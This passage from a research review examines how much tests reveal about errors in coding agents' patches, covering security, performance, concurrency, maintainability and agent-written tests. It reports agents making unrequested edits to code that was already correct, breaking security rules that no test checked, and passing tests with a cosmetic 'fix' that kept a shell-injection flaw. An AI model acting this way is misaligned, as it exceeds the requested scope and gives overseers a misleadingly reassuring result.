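| Written by Qwen3.5-35B | (not tried) | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 65.3% |
| Taken from the benchmark's grading tests | 89.7% | 69.4% |

Qwen's repairs got worse when it used its own tests as feedback. Only 22.2% of those tests failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's tests. The rest of Qwen's tests could push the agent away from a correct patch. Part of the gain from good tests may come from the additional attempts, but the drop with Qwen's tests shows that additional attempts alone are not enough.

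*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap. Its system solved 94.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks the researchers could run when it was given the human-written tests, and 68.0% when it had to write its own. On the tasks where all of its own tests were valid, it solved 93.3%. The 94.3% overstates what a developer could expect, because the same tests guided the agent and graded its work. The 93.3% probably reflects easier issues, since those that a model can turn into valid tests are likely to be clearer than average.

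An agent can also misread test results. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), the model Qwen3.5 built web applications and interpreted their test failures. Its misreadings led to needless repairs and used up the permitted rounds of feedback before it reached the real defects. Working out the expected result beforehand helps. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), an agent that reasoned through inputs and expected outputs before generating tests solved 68% of a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 61% without this step.

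A set of tests can help an agent even when many of them are wrong. In *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a detailed description of the problem, a patch based on it, and ten test scripts. If the patch fails some of the scripts, the agent revises the description and tries again, for up to four rounds, and the system keeps the version that passes the largest share. On average, only 23% of the scripts were correct after one round and 46% after four. With DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent still solved 46 of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 35 for the best of five other methods. Replacing the tests with a language model that judged the descriptions lowered the share of solved tasks by almost 8 percentage points on average across models and benchmarks. The scripts probably help because the system uses them to compare versions, so one wrong script matters less than it would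 if it were the agent's only target.

A correct test can still be too narrow. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a simple agent that solved 74 of 100 issues and replaced its own bug-reproducing tests with tests from three specialized generators. With the three generators' tests, it solved 71, 71 and 73 issues. These differences are small. Even on issues where the generated test correctly captured the bug, the number solved changed by only −1, 0 and +2.

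A generated test can miss part of an issue, as happened with Django issue 13512. Django's administration pages displayed Chinese characters in certain data fields as codes such as `\u4e2d`, both in the form for editing a field and on the page that only displays it. The generated test checked only the form. The agent repaired the form, saw the test pass and submitted the patch, but the display page still showed codes. SWE-Doctor therefore splits each issue into separate requirements and writes a test for each. It also runs the tests in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, to collect evidence about the cause. On SWE-Bench Pro it solved 59.4% of issues on average, 8 to 9 percentage points more than two simpler agents.

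Narrow tests may also explain why GPT-5.6 gained so little from its own tests on SWE-Bench Pro in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. Its own tests raised its score from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's tests raised it to 73.4%. The median SWE-Bench Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, so a test of one behaviour leaves more of the task unchecked.

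Finally, the test should not depend on the agent's own reading of the task. An agent that overlooks empty lists when it writes the code will probably overlook them in the test too. In Django issue 14765, the agent's first patch checked the type of `real_apps` only if Python treated the value as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check for empty lists. A test from the separate test-writing agent used an empty list and failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

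Tao and colleagues point out that two agents can still misread a task in the same way. On seven of the 50 tasks in Mehta's study, at least three of the four models made five submissions without solving the task, so a test written by another model may repeat the error. An expected result from the person who requested the change, or from a trusted program such as GCC, is less likely to repeat it.

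## What share of an agent's functional errors do existing tests expose?

On SWE-bench Verified, the tests exposed roughly two thirds of the known wrong attempts by the leading agents of 2025, and just over half for the highest-scoring agent. A functional error here means that the code does the wrong thing. Working code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain does not count, though maintainers may still object to it.

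Exposed errors are easy to count because each one makes a test fail, but counting missed errors requires finding them in patches that passed. SWE-ABS, the project behind the Django password example, finds them by having a language model write stronger tests.

### How SWE-ABS finds missed errors

Yu and colleagues published SWE-ABS in March 2026. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 receives the issue, the human fix and the tests that came with that fix. The process then runs as follows:

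1. GPT-5 writes more tests for the issue, including unusual inputs. It then loosens any check that only the human fix would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program looks for untested code near the change. It traces which lines supply values to the changed lines and which lines use values from them, within the same function or class, and notes which of these lines no test executes.
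3. GPT-5 adds tests that execute those lines.
4. GPT-5 creates plausible wrong patches. It alters the human fix so that the program misbehaves in some case but still passes the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each altered patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the human fix.
5. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it and accepts the human fix. If a patch that behaves like the human fix fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

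In one task, the astronomy library Astropy reads a data format that marks missing values with the word `NO`. Astropy should accept the word in capitals or small letters. The human fix checks `v.upper() == "NO"`, which allows any mixture. The altered patch checks `v == "NO" or v == "no"`. It passes the original tests, which contain only those two spellings, but fails a test with `No`.

Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. These tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The first-place agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped to fifth as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

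Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 solved only part of the issue. Most of the others mishandled types or boundary cases. One logic error involved the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button copies a record and should appear for anyone allowed to add records, but the agent showed it only to users who could both add and change them. No original test tried a user who could add records but not change them. In one boundary error, a patch to the documentation tool Sphinx rewrote the expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python, and the original tests did not include an empty tuple.

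### From rejected patches to the share exposed

These counts give an estimate of how many wrong attempts the original tests exposed:

```
attempts (30 agents × 500 tasks)              15,000
passed the original tests                     11,041
failed the original tests                      3,959
passed, but rejected by the stronger tests     2,184

share exposed = 3,959 / (3,959 + 2,184) = 64%
```

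The top agent failed the original tests on 106 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected its patches for another 83. The original tests therefore exposed 106 of its 189 wrong attempts, or 56%. The highest share among the 30 agents is 73%, for OpenHands with GPT-5. These figures count attempts, and one wrong attempt can contain several faults.

The share depends heavily on how good the agent is. Yu and colleagues also tested a range of models that had only a command line to work with, and the same calculation gives these results for four of them:

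| Model | Passed original tests | Passed stronger tests | Passing patches that were wrong | Wrong attempts exposed by original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 61% |

About a quarter of each model's passing patches were wrong, whether the model was weak or strong. The share exposed falls because better models fail visibly much less often, while their passing patches remain about as unreliable. If s is the share of attempts that pass and w is the share of passing patches that are wrong, then:

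```
share exposed = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + s × w)
```

If a quarter of the solutions that pass the tests are wrong (w = 0.25), the tests expose 80% of the errors of an agent that passes half its tasks, but only 31% for an agent that passes 90%. The share of errors a suite exposes can therefore fall as an agent passes more tasks, even if the tests don't change.

The 64% is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The stronger tests must miss some faults too, partly because the search for untested code doesn't go beyond the changed function or class. Each wrong patch they miss inflates the estimate.

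However, the stronger tests may reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with an added test that required some detail of the human fix. One added test for the testing tool pytest required a displayed value to be no longer than 42 characters, only because the human fix cut it off there. The researchers corrected these tests before the final count. Excluding every rejection on those 53 tasks would leave 1,683 rejections and raise the share of errors that existing tests expose to about 70%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

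An agent also has weaker tests than the ones behind this estimate. The tests that came with the human fix do not exist yet while the agent is working, so it has only the project's older tests and any it writes itself. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) evaluated generated tests on large pools of agents' patches for 619 tasks. In the best setup, the tests identified the human fix as correct on 59.29% of tasks. Only 9.21% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong, a strict standard because one misjudged patch fails the task.

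### Why other estimates differ

Earlier work found fewer wrong patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just the files that SWE-bench uses for grading, and this exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. In one of them, a new function for encoding Django's session data produced output that the existing decoding function could not read. The project already had a test for the decoder, but in a file that SWE-bench did not run.

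Wang and colleagues then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for differences in behaviour between each patch and the human fix. The tool picks functions that lead to the changed code, then prompts GPT-4o mini with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to remove flaky ones. PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

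SymPy, for example, checks that a point's coordinates are not imaginary. With automatic evaluation off, this check also wrongly rejected ordinary coordinates. The human fix repaired the check, while an agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off, which the human fix rejected and the agent's patch accepted.

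A patch can behave differently and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not tell whether the other 51 were correct, mostly because the issues did not specify what should happen. From this sample and the results of the full test suites, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

The three agents failed the original tests in 623 of their 1,500 attempts. If 11% of the passing patches were wrong, those tests exposed about 87% of the wrong attempts. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, they exposed about 70%. SWE-ABS is fairly directly comparable for OpenAI's model o3, which passed 58.4% of tasks in the command-line test, almost the same as the three agents' average. In the SWE-ABS results, the original tests exposed 74% of o3's wrong attempts. Much of the gap between the two studies therefore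 probably comes from the stronger agents in SWE-ABS and from how each study treats behaviour that the issue leaves open.

The lowest count comes from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with the same lead author as SWE-ABS. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests from the issue, the code and the original tests. They ran these on the human fix and on patches from 45 agents, and two of the researchers reviewed each disagreement. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, where 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. The extra tests also exposed wrong patches on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks. One was for Seaborn, a plotting library that should ignore missing values when it fits a curve. The original test left out values in both the x and the y data, so it did not reveal that the agent's patch stopped with an error when values were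 missing from only one of them.

UTBoost also exposed mistakes in the grading program, which reads test results from a log. When the log entry for a Django test ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment for the name of the test. Repairing this showed that 79 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, some of which the extra tests had also exposed. Together, the repair and the extra tests exposed 169 wrong patches on the benchmark. A mistake in reading the log can therefore hide a failed test from the person or program that should act on it.

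UTBoost's count is low mainly because its search was weaker. It used a single older model, did not target unexecuted lines or plausible mistakes, and could examine only tasks that at least one agent had passed. When SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105. With that number, the original tests would appear to have exposed 97% of wrong attempts instead of 64%, although the patches are the same.

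The percentages in the three studies also refer to different groups of patches:

| Method | Patches judged | Found wrong | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 584 passing patches for 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) | a new test fails and researchers agree that the original tests were too weak |
| PatchDiff | 77 passing patches that behave differently from the human fix | 22 (28.6%), with 51 undecided | researchers compare the behaviour with the issue |
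| SWE-ABS | 11,041 passing patches for all tasks | 2,184 (19.78%) | a new test fails, after researchers have checked the tests for excessive strictness |

### False alarms

Some tests are so strict that they reject correct code, and these failures look the same in the results as failures caused by real errors.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July 2026, found both kinds of bad test. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task in its own code environment, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, which resulted in 249 being labelled broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter did not flag.

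The audit sorted the problems into four groups: tests that require details the task doesn't mention, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little. The first three mostly cause false alarms. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

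Tests that check too little were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The two reviews disagreed most here, which suggests that missing checks are harder to spot than excessive ones.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the same 731 tasks and published a repaired version in October 2026. They repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89. The main problem in 247 of these 480 tasks was a fault in the grading program or its environment. In 141 it was that the tests required something the instructions never stated, and in 34 it was that the tests were insufficient.

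One repaired task asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name could not be read, the hidden test required `Sample`, so agents that followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app` failed. Once the instructions said to remove `.app`, all five systems tested solved the task. Another task, which added a cache (a store for results that a program may need again), had the opposite problem. Its tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. The researchers dropped that task.

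False alarms also inflate the 64% figure, because the calculation counts every visible failure as an exposed error. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined. The top agent in the SWE-ABS study failed only 106 tasks, so flawed tests or descriptions could account for a large share of its failures. Nobody has counted how many of the 3,959 visible failures were correct work. If a third were, the tests would have exposed 55% of the wrong attempts.

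### Newer models

SWE-ABS covers patches submitted up to December 2025, and tests expose far fewer errors in patches from more recent models. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 passes 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra passes 96.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested, passes 87.2%.

Claude Opus 5 fails only four tasks, so the share of its wrong attempts that the tests expose depends almost entirely on how many of its 638 passing patches are wrong. Dan and colleagues did not measure this. The tests would have exposed about 38% of the wrong attempts if 1% of the passing patches were wrong, and about 6% if 10% were.

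There are reasons to expect fewer wrong patches on the repaired benchmark than in the SWE-ABS study. Dan and colleagues dropped 33 tasks for insufficient tests, and the descriptions of the remaining tasks are clearer. The models are also better and may have seen some of the human fixes in training.

But the researchers changed the tests for only one of the remaining tasks, adding a single assertion. SWE-ABS had found at least one wrong passing patch in 97 of 150 tasks sampled from the original SWE-Bench Pro, a far larger proportion than the 34 in 731 that Dan and colleagues classed as insufficiently tested. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and Yu and colleagues report a full inspection for excessive strictness only for SWE-bench Verified, so 97 may be too high. Still, writing tests against plausible wrong patches probably exposes gaps that people miss when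 they read a test suite.

### Errors that remain after the tests pass

The calculations so far concern tests that the agents could not see. When an agent can run the tests and works until they all pass, the tests affect the remaining errors differently.

Suppose an agent's first draft contains ten faults, and the project's tests expose six. The agent repairs those six and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The tests exposed 60% of the draft's faults and so helped the agent fix them, but they expose none of the four faults left in the finished change.

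This follows from the selection alone, even if the agent makes every repair honestly and correctly. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and the agent will notice only those that make a test fail.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on 449 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches and revised them using generated tests, and the researchers then checked the results with tests the model had not seen. Before revision, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the unseen tests. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests, but 64 of these (25.5%) failed the unseen tests. Revision therefore added a net 22 passing patches, 8 correct and 14 wrong. With GPT-4o, the share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

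Revising in response to the feedback increased the number of correct patches from both models. But passing the tests became slightly weaker evidence that a patch was correct, because most of the additional passing patches were wrong. The changes are small and both models are old. Wu and colleagues also warn that the experiment does not show that every form of revision against tests makes patches worse.

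An estimate such as 64% therefore does not apply to a finished change if the agent has already run the same tests and made them pass. Finding the remaining errors requires tests that the agent has not run, with other inputs or stricter expected results. Some of these tests may already be in the project. In the PatchDiff study, running the developers' existing test suites in full exposed 68 wrong patches.

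## Which errors do functional tests leave unchecked?

The estimates so far cover only code that produces wrong results. Code can also produce the right results but let strangers read customers' invoices, or take minutes to do a job that should take seconds. Functional tests rarely detect such errors because they check only that a feature works in ordinary use. Most of these errors could be tested for, but someone has to think of the problem first.

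### Security holes

Suppose an agent adds a page where the shop's customers can view their invoices:

```python
def invoice(user, number):
    return database.find_invoice(number)

def test_customer_sees_invoice():
    assert invoice(anna, 1001).total_cents == 4800
```

Anna sees her invoice and the test passes. But the function never uses `user`, so Ben can read the same invoice by typing in its number. This is a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit. Another test would expose it:

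```python
def test_other_customers_cannot_see_invoice():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        invoice(ben, 1001)
```

This test passes only if the function rejects Ben's request with an error. Projects often lack such tests because a feature request describes what customers should be able to do, and nobody lists everything they shouldn't. Developers often add the test only after someone has found the vulnerability.

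SusVibes, a benchmark first published in December 2025, uses these late additions to measure how often agents make the same mistakes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from Python projects whose developers had fixed a known vulnerability. For each task, they went back to the version just before the fix. The tests for the feature in that version became the functional tests, and the tests that arrived with the fix became the security tests. A language model then deleted the vulnerable feature and wrote a request to build it, without mentioning security. The researchers kept a task only if the tests gave these results on three versions of the code:

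| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Vulnerable feature | pass | fail |
| Fixed feature | pass | pass |

They also read every security test and rewrote those that required some detail of the human fix. The average task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

Zhao and colleagues tried 12 combinations of a model and an agent program. The most successful, Claude 4 Sonnet in the open-source program SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12, the figure was about 76%, ranging from 59% to 86%. The instructions already included a general reminder about security. Telling Claude exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of secure solutions only to 15.1%.

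One of the vulnerable solutions was for Django's `verify_password` function, which compares a password with the stored one. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs the slow password calculation so that the response takes as long as usual. Claude's version returned "no" immediately. The answer was correct, but an attacker could time the response to find out which usernames exist. A test can catch this without measuring time by counting how often the program calls the slow calculation.

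Newer agents do better. The security company Endor Labs reruns SusVibes tasks, and Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, and again in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), reports the results in the last four rows of this table:

| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 20% | 70% |
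| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 34% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% | 57% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because Endor Labs leaves out a few tasks with overly strict tests and gives no credit for solutions that a model appears to have copied or remembered. Still, a smaller share of working code is now vulnerable. But newer agents complete more tasks, so they deliver working, vulnerable code on 41% to 50% of tasks, about as often as Claude 4 Sonnet did (45%).

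Every SusVibes task comes from a place where a human programmer had already made a security mistake, so these percentages do not describe ordinary code. The same is true of results from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), whose 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of these tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

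The results varied greatly with the type of weakness:

| Type of weakness | Example | Working and secure (six agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | reading past the end of an array | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | an uploaded archive writes outside its folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | the program runs a user's text as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | loading a file creates objects of the attacker's choice | 19.0% |
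| Access control | Ben reads Anna's invoice | 18.3% |
| Input validation | the program accepts a negative quantity | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | the server fetches an internal address for an attacker | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | an answer includes private data | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain the order by where the defence comes from. Careful programmers check array limits anyway, and the code itself shows where a check belongs. A policy determines which data an answer may contain, and if the request doesn't state it, neither the agent nor a test writer can infer it from the code. Adding a sentence asking for secure code to each request raised the share of secure solutions by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of four models, and by one point for the fourth. The share of working solutions hardly changed. The reminder made little difference to the results in the last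 two rows of the table.

In one of these tasks, Kimi K3 had to write a Java service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because the service used the YAML library's default setting, which lets a file create almost any Java object. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe setting and passed both groups of tests.

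Some agents write less secure code than others partly because they are less likely to consider security at all. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen3.5-35B on SusVibes tasks for which both wrote working code. Qwen's code was less secure, and Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in security tended to be larger on tasks where it planned more than Qwen (correlation 0.50) or did more protective coding (0.65). The correlation for testing was only 0.19.

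The researchers then trained Qwen on four kinds of exercise: building features, building them with the risk named, listing the risks in a request, and writing tests that separate vulnerable code from secure code. One version of the model was trained further with hints about each vulnerability. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness not covered in training, this version raised the share of secure solutions from 7.7% to 19.2%. The share of working solutions rose from 20.5% to 38.5%, so half of the working solutions were still vulnerable.

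An agent can break a written security rule when no test checks it. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi 2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. Its instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, which attackers can use to smuggle in data. None of the programs checked for overlap, but all three passed the full public test suite. Of 25 conclusive attacks on them, 22 succeeded. Test feedback may even have done harm in another of the paper's experiments. Attacks on web-server code by MiniMax 2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% when it had repaired its code to pass functional tests. The rate was 25% again in another setting, so chance could explain the rise.

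In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) confirmed 170 such silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent programs. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. The cases still show how a repair can look convincing. One agent, asked to secure code that ran a user's text as a shell command, added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they contained only harmless input.

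### Slow code

Say the shop wants to find customers who have registered twice, and an agent writes a function that compares every account with every other. For n accounts, the function makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. In a test with 10 accounts, it makes 45 and finishes instantly. With the shop's real 100,000 accounts, it makes about 5 billion, which takes over eight minutes at ten million a second.

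A test could run the function on 100,000 accounts and fail if it takes longer than two seconds. The limit is hard to choose because the time also depends on the machine and what else it is running. A tight limit makes the test flaky, and a loose one lets slow code through. Counting comparisons or database queries instead avoids this problem, but works only if someone knows which operation will become the bottleneck.

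*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical compromise. In the scheduling program Cal.com, a function took about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. The agent Devin reduced this to about 70 milliseconds and added a test with a two-second limit. A maintainer suggested one second instead. If the test takes about 70 milliseconds, the function could become 14 times slower and still meet the one-second limit.

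Projects have practical reasons for avoiding more precise tests. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the performance suites of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours to run, and some results varied by 50% or more on the same hardware. In the cloud, researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

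Agents seldom add performance tests, even when a change is meant to improve speed. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. The agents changed tests in 37% of them, but only 11% contained a performance test or benchmark. The researchers then reran 30 merged fixes that included test changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered. The sample is small, but a reviewer who relied on passing tests could not have told which fixes made the software faster.

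The C compiler that Carlini's agents built is a larger example: it did very well on its test suites but produced slow programs. Agents working on an existing compiler can have the same problem. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tested agents on adding optimizations to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Some patches passed the tests for the optimization but made the compiler's output worse. Others improved the output but failed the tests, which required an exact pattern in it.

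Functional tests can miss increases in token use as well as in time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines successive releases of a coding agent whose project has more than 300 tests. None of the tests measures how many tasks the agent solves or how many tokens it uses. Several releases passed every check but made the agent less effective or more expensive to run.

### Faults under concurrency and load

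Some faults appear only when two things happen at once. This function reserves an item in the shop:

```python
def reserve(item):
    left = stock[item]
    if left == 0:
        return "sold out"
    stock[item] = left - 1
    return "reserved"
```

A test puts one item in stock and calls the reservation function twice. The first call returns "reserved", the second returns "sold out", and the test passes. On the live site, two customers may click at nearly the same moment. If both calls read the stock before either reduces it, both customers get a confirmation for the same item.

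If a millisecond passes between reading the stock and updating it, two requests that arrive at random moments within the same second have about a 0.2% chance of colliding. A test that sends one such pair will almost always pass, but a shop that receives 10,000 such pairs a year will sell about 20 items it doesn't have.

A test can check the requirement by forcing the order of steps that breaks it. The test pauses the first call just after it reads the stock, lets the second call read the stock too, and then lets both continue. To write this test, the developer has to suspect that line and build in a way to pause there. Sending thousands of simultaneous requests takes less insight, but it produces a flaky test. Developers tend to rerun or switch off flaky tests, even though the occasional failure here reveals a real bug.

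Functional tests can also miss errors that appear only under sustained load. If a function opens a database connection and doesn't close it after an error, a short test run uses up three or four connections and finishes before they run out. A server that allows 100 connections stops responding after the hundredth error, perhaps days after the release. A test could trigger 101 errors in a row, but most suites restart the program for each test, which hides problems that build up over time.

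Agents do write code with faults of this kind. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Qwen3.8-Max's attempts stood out for deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and for code whose running time grew out of control.

### Code that is hard to maintain

An agent adding an invoice page might copy the tax formula from `tax_cents` instead of calling the function. Both copies give the right answer and every test passes. The duplication was a poor choice from the start, but it causes no failure until the tax rate changes and a developer updates only one copy.

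Functional tests can't detect duplicated code, overlong functions or a poor fit with the rest of the project if the program behaves correctly. Linters can find some duplicated blocks and overlong functions, but maintainers usually judge whether a change fits the project by reading the code.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' judgement of code with test results. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 pull requests covering 95 tasks. The pull requests came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each one. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

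Reviewers also disagree about good code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted maintainer scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing pull requests, even after allowing for reviewers' inconsistency.

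The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the issue but broke other code, and some did not solve the issue properly. The last two groups are functional errors that passed the tests, so only part of the gap reflects maintainability. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patches did not work properly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

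METR does not treat the gap as proof that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after a review, as human developers usually do. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style objections. The maintainers worked without CI, because the code was too old for the projects' current servers, and they knew only that the patches had passed some tests. METR also told them not to object to missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

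### Unrequested changes

An agent may complete its task but also make changes that the task didn't ask for. For example, an agent asked to correct tax rounding might also rename a column in the monthly sales export from `tax` to `tax_cents`. The new name is arguably better, but the accountant's spreadsheet depends on the old one and stops working.

A test that compares the whole export with a saved copy would fail if the name changed. But it covers only one output, and nobody can write a test for every unrequested change an agent might make. If an extra edit leaves the tested behaviour intact, all tests pass, and only someone who compares the changed lines with the request will notice the edit.

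The extreme case is a task that needs no change at all. Such tasks are common because bug reports often describe problems that someone has already fixed. In Mehta's small trial, models edited correct code in most runs. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They applied the human fix to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug reports. Any edit to the program counted as a failure, but changes to tests, comments and documentation did not. Five models from late 2025 and early 2026 made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

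Many agents never tried to reproduce the bug before they began to edit. Others found that the problem was already gone and changed the code anyway. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, as this table of the cases in which agents correctly left the code alone shows:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bug report | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
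| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling an agent to reproduce the bug was not enough. The improvement came from stating that changing nothing was an acceptable outcome.

Giving agents permission to make no changes also makes them more likely to leave faulty code alone when it looks finished. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a wrong fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code unchanged in 70.7% of cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81.3% when it also had permission to make no changes. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The benchmark's tests failed on all of this code, but they were not in the repository, so an agent could see the remaining fault only by writing a test or script that reproduced it.

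## How strong are the tests that agents write?

An agent that builds software from scratch has no existing tests, so it must write its own or work without any. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six agents write such tests. The best agent's suites detected 55.5% of the planted faults, although almost all of its tests were correct.

### Tests written from a specification

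TestSuiteBench contains 165 open-source command-line programs written in Rust, Go, C or C++. For each one, the agent receives a written specification, typically about 5,600 words long, and has up to six hours to write a complete test suite. It sees neither the program nor its source code. The researchers built the tasks as follows:

1. They took working programs from an earlier benchmark, along with large sets of tests for them. The median program has 679 of these reference tests.
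2. A coding agent wrote a specification that describes all the behaviour the reference tests check.
3. Agents made mutants of each program. Each mutant breaks a single requirement and fails a reference test chosen in advance. On average, 74 mutants per program remained after the researchers discarded those that too many other tests detected.
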